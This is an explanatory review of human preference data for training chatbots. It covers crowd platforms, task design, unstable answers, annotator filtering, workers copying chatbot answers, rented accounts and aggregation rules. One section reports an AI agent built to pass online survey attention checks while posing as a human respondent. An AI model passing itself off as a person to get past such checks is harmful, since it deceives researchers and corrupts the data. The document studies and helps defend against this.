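Choices that people marked "slightly better" were the least stable, and the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. Strong preferences are probably also the most reliable when collected quickly, though this study didn't vary the time people had. When developers discard the strength of a preference before training, a choice the annotator might reverse on another day counts as much as one they would make every time.

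## How platforms and task screens change the answers

The same two chatbot answers can get different votes on Mechanical Turk and Prolific because the platforms let in different people and the task may look different on each. A developer who switches platform and redesigns the screen at the same time can't tell which change affected the votes. Researchers have mostly studied the two effects separately, using surveys and simple labelling tasks more often than preference pairs.

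### Which people a platform lets through

The company CloudResearch recruits workers from Mechanical Turk for researchers and can block those it considers unreliable, which makes the first effect unusually easy to isolate. Peer, Rothschild and colleagues (2021), in *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, tested CloudResearch with the block off and then on.

In September 2020, researchers collected 2,429 responses from five suppliers with no filters. Of the workers recruited through CloudResearch, 46.6% passed both of the survey's attention checks, compared with 45.5% of those recruited directly through Mechanical Turk. In March 2021, the researchers surveyed another 1,461 people with CloudResearch's block switched on. CloudResearch's workers then passed more often than Prolific's members, and both groups did much better than workers recruited directly through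 Mechanical Turk.

The second study required an approval score of at least 95%, a common filter, but the gap remained. The first study set no minimum, yet its median worker reported a score of 98%. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* offers a reason: academics usually have to pay everyone who finishes a study, so careless accounts get few rejections.

Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, surveyed about 500 American adults on each of four services, along with 555 students. A respondent counted as high-quality only if they failed no more than one of five attention checks, took at least three minutes, and left a sensible comment or none. They also needed a unique account, internet address and location, and had to say at the end that their own data were good. In the table, the companies Qualtrics and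 Dynata supply respondents from survey panels.

| Source of respondents | Passed both attention checks with no filters (Peer and colleagues) | High-quality respondents (Douglas and colleagues) | Correlation between two answers to the same question (Douglas and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 68.7% | 67.9% | 0.87 |
| CloudResearch | 46.6% | 62.0% (filters on) | 0.87 |
| Mechanical Turk | 45.5% | 26.4% | 0.54 |
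| Qualtrics | 22.5% | 53.2% | 0.88 |
| Dynata | 22.1% | – | – |
| Students | – | 52.8% | 0.69 |

The last column is the most relevant to preference data. Respondents said how much they thought the government should invest in green energy, then answered the same question 21 questions later. A correlation of 0.87 means the first answer accounts for about 76% of the variation in the second, compared with 29% for a correlation of 0.54. Few people change their minds about energy policy within a ten-minute survey, so many of the Mechanical Turk answers were probably noise.

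The 26% figure for Mechanical Turk is based on a stricter standard than it may seem, though. At least 88% of the workers passed each of four attention checks, and 76% passed the fifth. But only 53% had a location that no other worker shared, and only 54% vouched for their own data in the final question. Two accounts at the same location may belong to one person or to a couple. Workers who admitted to being distracted also counted as low quality, unlike those who lied about it.

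Douglas and colleagues had no funding from any of the platforms, which matters because much of the other evidence comes from people with a stake in the result. Three of the five researchers on Peer and colleagues' paper worked for Prolific. An early version of the paper suggested that researchers' use of other platforms reflected a "market failure", which prompted a rebuttal from CloudResearch's side, *Reply to MTurk, Prolific or panels?* (2021). The rebuttal objected that the comparison had switched off many of CloudResearch's filters, and Peer and colleagues then added the second study. They later published an erratum to *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, which corrected some of its figures on dishonesty but did not change the conclusions.

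The largest recent comparison, Gordon and colleagues' *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), also has ties to Prolific. Prolific funded the work and employs two of its authors, and a third used to advise the company, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). The study recruited 5,200 people from ten platforms. Panels that recruit their own members did better than services that mix several sources, and open marketplaces did worst. A smaller study, *Caution when Crowdsourcing* (2025), found high-quality data from 43% of 345 Prolific participants and 10% of 354 Mechanical Turk workers. The percentages vary with each study's definition of quality, but Mechanical Turk also did worse than Prolific in the one comparison by researchers with no ties to either.

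A platform with more attentive people doesn't necessarily have more typical ones. In Douglas and colleagues' samples, women made up 36% of the Mechanical Turk workers and 68% of the Prolific members, while strong Republicans made up 22% and 7%, respectively. The average Qualtrics respondent was 64. A developer who leaves Mechanical Turk for Prolific therefore gets both more careful reading and a different set of opinions. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* compares a Prolific sample with one that matched the American census on age, education, income and other characteristics, and raises the same concern.

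### The same task on a different screen

To isolate the effect of the screen, an experimenter has to draw people from one pool and vary only what they see. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) describes such an experiment on "annotation sensitivity", survey methodologists' term for how much labels depend on how they are collected. (Gordon is the Prolific researcher who led the ten-platform comparison.) Annotators marked tweets as offensive, hateful or neither, using five versions of the task that arranged the questions differently. Depending on the version, they called 52% to 59% of the tweets offensive and 27% to 34% hateful. The balanced accuracy of models trained on the five sets of labels ranged from 77% to 80% for offensive language and from 68% to 70% for hate speech.

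A seven-point swing would matter in preference data. If 52% of people choose answer A over answer B, the Bradley–Terry formula puts A ahead by ln(0.52/0.48) = 0.08. If 59% choose A from the same pair, the gap is 0.36, more than four times as large.

The previous task can also affect how an annotator judges the next one. A mediocre answer may look good right after a terrible one, or the bad impression may carry over and lower its mark. Eckman and colleagues recommend shuffling the tasks for each annotator. This keeps an answer from following the same one every time, but it doesn't make any single judgment independent of what came before.

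Whether the screen offers a tie button affects how well votes reflect preferences. Imagine 100 annotators, of whom 42 prefer A, 18 prefer B and 40 have no preference. With a tie button, those who have a preference favour A by 70% to 30%. Without one, the other 40 must choose too. If they choose at random, A wins by about 62 to 38. If they all click the answer on the left, A wins by 82 to 18 when it is on the left and loses by 42 to 58 when it is on the right. Randomly placing the answers brings the average back to 62 to 38, but the developer still can't see that 40 of the votes came from people with no preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that an "I don't know" option can shift opinion survey results dramatically.

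Scores and choices can also conflict. Ghafouri and colleagues cite psychology experiments from 1971 in which people chose one option but gave the other a higher number. Someone might choose the short tomato answer over the long one but give the long one a higher score out of 100, perhaps because scoring prompts them to count what each answer covers. A developer who converts those scores into preference pairs would then record the opposite of that person's choice.

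The evidence on explanations, warnings and shorter instructions is weaker, because it comes from teams improving their own tasks. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) asked 599 Prolific members to compare messages that AI agents had drafted for users, and to mark whether each message leaked private information or left out something relevant. After three trials with five people each, the team simplified the instructions, set a minimum length for written explanations, added warnings for contradictory answers and cut the workload. In the final data, two annotators chose the same message 78% of the time, but because the trials changed several things at once, it is unclear which changes helped. Eckman and colleagues recommend putting definitions on the screen instead of behind a link and writing for a tenth-grade reader, but this advice also comes from survey practice.

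A written explanation gives the developer something to check. Tamber and colleagues had an AI model flag vague explanations, reviewed the frequently flagged annotators by hand, and removed the confirmed offenders along with all their work. This probably catches careless people, but it may also catch careful people who write badly, or whose whole reason on a question of taste is that "it just sounds kinder."

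Some screens also show output from an AI system. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw a table of company emissions with an AI-suggested figure and had to say whether the figure was correct. The AI suggested 523, but the table showed 533. Suggestions like this can make people too willing to accept the AI's answer. Tamber and colleagues gave annotators an AI summary of which facts appeared in which message, but showed it only after the annotators had committed to a judgment, which they could then revise.

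The information a screen leaves out can matter as much as its layout. Tamber and colleagues' annotators saw the two messages but not the full record of what the agent had looked up, so they rarely noticed a missing fact unless the other message included it. Annotators agreed on omissions 76% of the time, but they seldom marked any, and two people who each flagged 16.5% of messages at random would agree 72% of the time (0.165² + 0.835²).

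### Answers with no opinion behind them

These effects raise the possibility that some annotators have no preference for a screen to distort. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people, when asked the same political question months apart, gave close to random answers. Survey researchers call an answer from someone with no settled opinion a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that RLHF has the same problem, and that developers should find out which responses are preferences before arguing about how to combine them. They place responses on a range, from those that give no information about a person's values to those that give a great deal.

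| Kind of response | What happened | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person had no opinion and answered because the task required it | Drop it or count it for less |
| Constructed preference | The person formed a view on the spot from whatever stood out | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | The person misread the task or the answer | Fix the task or screen annotators |
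| Genuine preference | The person holds a real view, firmly or loosely | Train on it, and keep disagreements |

They propose that the developer test a preference in four ways: repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the two answers, or ask about several items that involve the same value. A genuine preference should stay the same each time, but these tests don't detect differences in interpretation. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every test while answering different questions.

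The researchers then looked for instability in two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot replies from 1 to 100, they found 44 cases where someone gave the same reply from the same model two scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

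These 44 cases were all selected for being inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The researchers also sorted them partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 greetings and similar exchanges were classed as non-attitudes. The rating scale can also cause inconsistency, since an annotator who gives a routine greeting 50 one day and 100 the next may think it was fine both times and be unsure what number "fine" deserves. Ghafouri and colleagues report an overall count of 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in the main text but 24,138 out of 43,933 in an appendix, apparently using the same threshold.

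The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer evidence about wording. Its 100 Prolific participants rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they judged equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for ways to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

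Such swings matter less for training if they cancel out across raters. On a pair about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the average ratings were 48.2 and 49.3, so a developer with enough raters would hardly notice. On the reactor pair, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, and adding raters wouldn't close that gap. It is hard to know which pattern is more common, because there were only three equivalent pairs and a single researcher decided what counted as equivalent.

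### Where the 18.6% comes from

The paper claims that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests in *PluriHarms*. Nobody in that dataset rated the same request twice, so "inconsistent" here does not mean that annotators gave the same request different ratings.

Ghafouri and colleagues instead grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied across *different* requests within a theme. They divided this by the variance they would expect if they drew the same number of that person's ratings at random:

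inconsistency = variance within the theme / expected variance of a random set

Two hypothetical raters, Ana and Ben, score the same five privacy requests, which run from mild to serious. Ana rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, a variance of 800. Ben rates them 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100, a variance of 50. If the expected variance of a random set is 800 for both, Ana's ratio is 1 and Ben's is 0.06. The paper treats a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Yet Ana put the requests in the same order as Ben, drew sharper distinctions between them and might give the same scores next week. The measure partly favours people who react to the topic over people who react to the particular request.

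The filter also dropped more annotators than "most inconsistent" suggests, because it split them at the median and removed half. The half that stayed rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the half that was removed. Because the halves were equal in size, filtering raised the overall average by only half that gap, or about 6.6 points, though the paper describes it as a 13-point shift.

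To count reversals, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and called a request harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with draws from everyone, draws from the "consistent" half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and draws from the other half changed it on 11. These counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, which may be where the headline figure of 18.6% comes from, but the paper doesn't explain how the researchers calculated it. It also doesn't report how many verdicts would change if they dropped half of the annotators at random.

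The choice of requests also raises the number. Li and colleagues deliberately filled their dataset with borderline cases, aiming for 64% of requests to fall in the middle three of eleven harm levels. Verdicts flip easily on requests near the cutoff, and an ordinary collection would contain fewer of those requests.

Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test whether the filter removes people with unusual but sincere views, and their results give reason to worry that it does. Inconsistency correlated at −0.65 with average harm ratings, so the filter removed mostly permissive people. The researchers took this to mean that unstable judgments lean towards permissiveness. It could equally mean that permissive people judge each request on its details, which the measure scores as instability. Age, politics and other traits barely predicted who counted as inconsistent, so the filter doesn't seem to remove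 any demographic group disproportionately, but it could still remove people who share an outlook across those groups. Repeating some of the requests would have helped to separate the two explanations.

The reactor example and Converse's surveys still support the basic argument that annotators sometimes answer without a preference, because neither depends on a filter. But the 18.6% figure is poor evidence of how much bad data there is, and a developer who copied the filter might train a stricter model while believing it had only removed noise.

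### What a filter costs

Attention checks have a better record, at least where many people aren't reading the questions. Peer and colleagues gave respondents 18 statements about whether they enjoy thinking, some worded in reverse, and measured how consistent each group's answers were. A score near 1 means the answers fitted together closely, and 0 means they were unrelated. Mechanical Turk workers who passed both attention checks scored 0.94, while those who failed scored −0.12, so excluding those who failed would have removed a lot of noise. On Prolific the scores were 0.92 and 0.86. Excluding those who failed there would have removed 156 of 499 people, most of whose answers seem to have made sense.

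Some people who fail attention checks are reading closely. Peer and colleagues used the statement "I currently don't pay attention to the questions I'm being asked in the survey" as a check and failed anyone who didn't choose "strongly disagree". An honest person who was slightly distracted might fail by choosing "disagree". Douglas and colleagues mention a respondent who answered the statement "All my friends are aliens" with a thoughtful remark about life on other planets. They also cite evidence that checks change how people experience a survey, so even those who pass may answer differently because of them.

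Screening can remove most of a sample. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers*, describe another team's Mechanical Turk sample of 529 people. Eligibility rules removed 193, a quiz about the consent form removed 136, and 60 didn't finish, which left 140 before the team applied its remaining criteria. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, recommend running a broad first study and inviting only the good respondents to the main one. This avoids paying for a long task done badly, but everyone in the main study has then passed the same test, so the whole sample shares whatever the test selects for besides care.

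Many projects use a qualification test in the same way. Eckman and colleagues recommend that annotators pass a set of items with agreed answers before they start. If the set includes matters of taste, annotators must share the taste of whoever wrote the answers to pass.

Screening annotators by how often they agree with others carries the largest risk of skewing the opinions collected. OpenAI used a screen of this kind for InstructGPT, comparing annotators' choices with those of its own researchers. Suppose 100 annotators compare short answers with detailed ones. Seventy prefer short answers, 30 prefer detailed ones, and each votes for their preferred kind 90% of the time. Short answers win 66% of the votes, and two randomly chosen annotators agree 55% of the time. If the developer drops everyone who usually disagrees with the majority, all 30 who prefer detailed answers are likely to go.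 Short answers then win 90% of the votes, and agreement rises to 82%, which makes the data look much better even though the remaining annotators are reading no more carefully than before.

Repeating items is a fairer screen for people with unpopular tastes, because they can still pass by choosing the same way twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. At 50 cents a judgment, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

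Even a cutoff based on consistency can exclude many ordinary annotators. Suppose a developer keeps only people who make the same choice on at least 14 of 20 repeated pairs. About 6% of people who click at random would pass by luck, and about 9% of those who repeat their choices 80% of the time would fail. But the volunteers in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their choices only 68% of the time, and 47% of people like them would fail. Close comparisons make ordinary annotators look unreliable, so the same cutoff would exclude many more of them from a project full of close comparisons than from one with obvious winners. Giving less weight to unstable choices, which Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest, would at least keep those people in the data.

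## AI-written answers and false identities

Attention checks and repeated questions can show a requester that an account gives careful, consistent answers, but they can't show who produced those answers. Some annotators have a chatbot do the task. Some accounts are used by someone other than their registered owner, and a few run automatically.

### Workers who hand the task to a chatbot

In June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT appeared, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West tried to measure how many crowd workers were using it in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense a medical paper's abstract from about 400 words to about 100, which takes a person several minutes but a chatbot can do in a few seconds. They also had summaries that people had written of the same abstracts before ChatGPT existed.

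They trained a classifier to distinguish those older summaries from ones they generated with ChatGPT, then ran it on 46 new summaries from 44 workers. It put the chance of AI writing above 50% for 21 of them (46%) and above 98% for 15 (33%). The task page had logged keystrokes, which let the researchers check the classifier. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 33% estimate runs from 20% to 45%.

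The same team and others repeated the task on Prolific a month later and estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used AI (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). They then randomly assigned 720 people to versions that asked them not to use it, made copying harder, or did both. Together, asking directly and showing the abstract as an image cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Thirty-one workers had almost certainly used AI, since they finished impossibly fast or pasted in traces of the ChatGPT website. Only 11 of them admitted it.

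A requester could easily mistake the AI summaries for better work, because they kept more of the abstracts' key terms than the human summaries did (40.1% compared with 31.2%). But the AI summaries also resembled each other much more, with a similarity score of 45.6% compared with 27.1%.

Contractors who work on OpenAI's models have continued to use AI to write their answers. One told Cox in September 2026 that people "are let go for it all the time". Another, who had lost a job over it, wanted "a little boost" with joyless work. Mercor says its contracts ban AI use and that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI. Some projects have ten thousand or more contractors, but Cox does not say how many have been dismissed, so the rate is unknown.

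An internal document tells OpenAI's reviewers, who check contractors' work, not to use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because "They are not reliable." A test by Veselovsky and colleagues offers some support for this, as GPTZero caught six of ten summaries written by ChatGPT. Their own classifier did far better, but they had built it for one task and one chatbot. The reviewers have to judge the overall pattern instead, looking for signs such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. The document also tells them not to explain their suspicions, because contractors could then hide their AI use more easily, but this leaves innocent contractors with nothing specific to answer.

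### A click leaves nothing to read

Most of these signs come from written text. An annotator who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and clicks on its choice leaves no wording to inspect. The proportion of annotators who do this is unknown, and the estimate of a third for summaries is a poor guide because the time saved depends on the task. A chatbot could save most of the work of comparing two long answers that take seven minutes to compare by hand, but asking it about two pictures would take longer than looking at them.

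Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, tested whether a requester could use annotators' choices alone to identify those who copied from AI. They took 10,461 comparisons that Prolific members had made between chatbot answers. They replaced some annotators' choices with GPT-4's, and others' with random choices or the same choice most of the time, then scored every annotator.

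Agreement with other annotators is a weak test here, because people who copy the same chatbot agree with each other. In the researchers' method, the requester has an AI model label the same pairs, then looks separately at each group of pairs that the AI labeled the same way. Annotators gain when their choice matches someone else's on the same pair, and lose when it matches that person's choice on a different pair.

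Suppose the AI picks answer A in every pair in a group. Careful readers choose A 90% of the time in half of these pairs and 30% of the time in the rest. Two careful readers match 70% of the time on the same pair and 52% on different pairs, so their score is the difference, 0.18. Someone who copies the AI always picks A, which gives the requester nothing beyond the AI's own answers. The copier matches a careful reader 60% of the time whether the pairs are the same or different, so the copier's score is zero.

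With this method, a randomly chosen original annotator outscored a randomly chosen fake 85% of the time, compared with 65% for plain agreement. The method works best when the requester uses the same model as the copiers. An annotator who sincerely shared the AI's taste on every pair would also score zero. Because the researchers invented the copiers, the experiment can't show how many real copiers there are.

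### A model's taste, recorded as human

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and 30% of annotators copy a chatbot that picks A. If the other annotators choose for themselves, A gets 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 72% of the votes. Two randomly chosen annotators then agree 60% of the time instead of 52%, so the data look cleaner. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the answers' scores more than doubles, from 0.41 to 0.94. If the chatbot picks B instead, A's share falls to 42% and B becomes the majority choice.

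If annotators consult the chatbot that the developer is training, its existing habits get recorded as human preferences. If they consult a competitor's chatbot, the new model picks up that chatbot's habits. In either case, the answers look human but contain what *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* calls "systematic, model-shaped distortions".

Copying can also make an AI judge seem more accurate than it is. Developers often test a judge by how often it agrees with human labels. Suppose a judge agrees with real people on 65% of pairs, but 30% of the labels came from annotators who copied the same model. The measured agreement is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.65 = 75.5%, because part of the test compares the judge with itself. The developer might then trust the judge with more of the work. Screening annotators by agreement makes this worse wherever the chatbot usually sides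 with the majority, because copiers pass more easily than people who answer for themselves.

### Rented and shared accounts

Outlier pays people according to the country they live in, which makes an American or European account valuable to someone elsewhere. In AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters posed as a Romanian account owner and advertised for someone to do the work in return for 40% of the earnings. They spoke to six people, all from Kenya. One said the owner of a Canadian account paid 50%. Another claimed to run a team of workers and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of their accounts.

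The trade in AI training accounts is visible, but its size is hard to judge. One messaging group that AlgorithmWatch reporters joined had about 1,000 members. Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to accounts, according to Briefly's *AI training is booming*, and Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content. But some of the advertised accounts may not exist. The AlgorithmWatch reporters paid $100 for one, received nothing, and were asked for another $50.

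A person working on a rented account may read every answer carefully, so the choices can be good even though the developer's record of who made them is wrong. If someone in Nairobi works on a Canadian account, the developer counts a Kenyan's preferences as Canadian. Balancing the data by country would then add weight to the wrong people's preferences. AlgorithmWatch also describes families who share one account. Their choices could look like those of one inconsistent person, who might fail a test that repeats questions. Conversely, a small team with 40 accounts can look like 40 independent annotators.

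False locations also explain much of what researchers had taken for bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a 2026 paper by Jaffe, Moss and colleagues. The researchers showed pictures of everyday objects to Mechanical Turk workers with a history of poor data. In 96% of cases, these workers used the Indian English name, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. The researchers invited suspicious respondents to video interviews and met real people, many with limited English. They also found Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker IDs for sale. One of the researchers, Leib Litman, co-founded CloudResearch, which sells protection against such accounts and so has an interest in the result. Still, the interviews are strong evidence that these particular respondents were human.

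### Automated respondents

Some respondents could soon be AI agents, programs that complete a survey on their own. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, published a paper in 2025 on an agent built to do this. It passed the checks 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a person.

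*Reply to Westwood* (2026), by Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, mainly objects that Westwood's experiment gave an agent a survey to complete, which is much easier than keeping an account on a panel. Platforms such as Prolific track members' devices and behaviour across many surveys, so an agent would also need a believable history. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company. The distinction between completing a survey and keeping an account is still useful, because Westwood showed what an agent can do but did not measure how many agents are on the platforms.

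Two studies from 2026 tried to measure this and got different results. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which Prolific funded, detected agents in 11–16% of responses from Mechanical Turk and in no more than 1% from any other platform. Most of the suspicious responses were poor, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripts, since the chatbots that the researchers tested did better than people on nearly all measures. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* used different tests and found failure rates from 6% to 41% across platforms, including about 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Mechanical Turk.

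Some of those who failed were people, since 2.4% of people failed when the researchers tested them in person. If that rate also holds online and the tests catch every agent, the 6% on Prolific implies that about 3.7% of respondents were agents. The true share would be lower if people online fail more often for other reasons, such as poor English or getting a chatbot's help with one question. Prolific's detector could also be missing some agents. It caught all 125 AI-completed surveys in a trial and wrongly flagged none of 124 human ones, but Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify it because the company hasn't given them access. Mechanical Turk had a high rate of suspicious responses in both studies. The studies cover survey platforms, so they don't show how many of the vendors' contractor accounts are automated.

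### The cost of catching people

Identity checks are the most direct defence against false accounts. CloudResearch requires a government ID and a matching selfie before anyone can take surveys on its panel. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it monitors behaviour for signs of fraud. A check at sign-up makes it harder to create accounts in bulk, but a vendor has to keep checking to find out who is working on an account a month later.

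*AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), by the privacy group noyb, describes repeated checks and constant monitoring. noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI with European regulators in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026) relays the details from a Reuters report. The complaints say that up to 19 trackers follow people while they work and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. The Paris research collective DiPLab found that someone could turn the record into a video of the whole work session. The complaints also say that workers had to submit identity documents and face videos, and that the checks recurred without explanation. Scale AI rejected the allegations and said that it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them, according to Popular AI's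 *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026). No regulator had found wrongdoing by early November.

Even detailed records are hard to interpret. Honest annotators often switch windows, so leaving the page doesn't prove that someone consulted a chatbot. Response times can also mislead. In 2026, one team suggested that unusual response times pointed to bots in its own Prolific data. After the psychologist Chetverikov challenged this in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, the team conceded in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that these patterns weren't enough to show that bots were present. It still considers agents a threat.

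When few people cheat, a small error rate can produce many false accusations. Suppose a vendor has 10,000 contractors, 1% of whom break the rules, and its test catches 90% of the cheats but also flags 2.4% of honest people. It flags 90 cheats and about 238 honest contractors, so nearly three-quarters of those flagged are innocent. If 5% break the rules, about a third of those flagged are innocent. A flag from a test like this is a reason to look more closely at someone's work, but poor grounds for dismissal.

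Researchers often act on weaker evidence. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowds. Forty-four of those 100 had noticed AI use, most often from the writing style or a fast completion time. Of the 44, 39% had rejected work and 39% had blocked workers. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in the survey. The survey probably attracted people who were already worried about AI-written answers.

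Supervised sessions give better evidence because somebody can see the annotator at work. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest laboratory studies or supervised online sessions when an answer must come from a human, and one of their respondents prefers a small in-house team with random checks. A developer could have such a group label a few hundred pairs and compare the results with the main crowd's. It would be a warning sign if the crowd's choices were much closer to a popular chatbot's than the supervised group's were, though differences in who took part could also explain it. But supervision costs more and excludes people who can't attend at a set time or don't want a stranger watching them work at home.

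### When answers are due in seconds

A platform that recruits in seconds has to do most of its checking in advance. It could verify everyone in a retainer pool when they join and still get answers two seconds after an alert. But Rapidata says it doesn't collect identities, so it has to rely on each anonymised account's record and on automatic checks during the task.

Very short tasks make cheating with a chatbot less attractive. A person choosing between two pictures in an app gains nothing by consulting a chatbot, and Velutharambath and colleagues point out that using one is more awkward on a phone than on a computer. Automation is a more plausible risk, because a program can answer quickly and as many times as the platform allows.

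Short visits also give the platform little evidence about any one account. In the dataset that Zhang and colleagues used, annotators made an average of about 180 comparisons each, enough to look for a pattern, but the median respondent in Rapidata's test gave three answers. The company could wait until an account had a longer record before counting its votes, but it would then lose many of the people who make its crowd so large.

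Interviews and human review take too long for a model that updates a few seconds after votes arrive. If a reviewer discovers the next day that some accounts were automated, the developer can delete their votes from the dataset, but the model has already learned from them. To remove their influence reliably, the developer would have to go back to a version saved before those votes and repeat the training without them.

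## How many votes become one reward, and what weighting can repair

People disagree even when every vote comes from a real person who read both answers. A developer who trains a single reward model has to combine these votes into one score for each answer, and the method affects whose preferences the chatbot learns.

### Losing the strength of a preference

Suppose 60% of annotators mildly prefer answer A and 40% strongly prefer answer B. The pooled votes record only that A won 60% of them, so a reward model trained on them with the Bradley–Terry formula scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The gap would be the same if A's supporters had the strong preference and B's the mild one. If A's supporters each gain one point of benefit from seeing A instead of B, and B's supporters each lose five, choosing A leaves people worse off than choosing B by an average of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 points.

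Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to leave out the grants, which barely helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money. The researchers call a customer's income "hidden context" because it affects the votes but isn't included in the reward model's data. They prove that no method using only comparisons can always rank answers by average benefit, even with unlimited data.

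Ignoring the strength of preferences also has an advantage. A rule that counted strength would give the most power to people with the most extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

Votes may also reflect some of the strength of people's preferences, because people with mild preferences choose less consistently. Suppose 60% of people mildly prefer A and pick it 60% of the time, while the other 40% strongly prefer B and pick it 95% of the time. A gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 38% of the votes, and B wins. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied how much this helps. In their model, each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and a number β sets how reliably people choose the answer they value more. At β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

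They measure a method's distortion, which is the best average benefit any chatbot could give divided by the benefit the trained chatbot does give. If each person supplies one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At β = 5 this is 2.53, so no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best average benefit. Standard RLHF does roughly twice as badly or worse when β is large, because it treats many people's votes as if they came from one "mythical user". These are worst cases, and results on an ordinary dataset could be much better.

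A developer could also try to record the strength of a preference directly. *ResponseRank* (2025) tests three signals of it: how long people took to choose, how strong they said it was, and how much annotators agreed. Response time was a weak signal in its data, perhaps because annotators spend part of that time in other windows.

### When there are more than two answers

When there are only two answers, pooling votes favours the one the majority prefers. When there are three or more, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The top-ranked answer can be one that most people like less than some other answer.

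*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people prefer red to green and green to blue. The other three prefer blue to red and red to green.

| Comparison | Votes |
|---|---|
| Red against green | 5 to 0 |
| Blue against red | 3 to 2 |
| Blue against green | 3 to 2 |

Blue beats both red and green, but red has seven votes in total, while blue has six and green has two. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these votes gives red a 58% chance of beating blue, although 60% of people chose blue over red. Red wins because everybody prefers it to green. If the developer had never offered green, blue would have won, so the developer's choice of losing answers can determine which answer the chatbot learns to give.

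A developer may want this result, since red is nobody's last choice and two of the five people put blue last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda count favours consensus options and smooths over sharp disagreement. It also warns that this smoothing can dilute a large group's strong preferences or erase rare but important ones. People who understand the rule may also gain by voting dishonestly.

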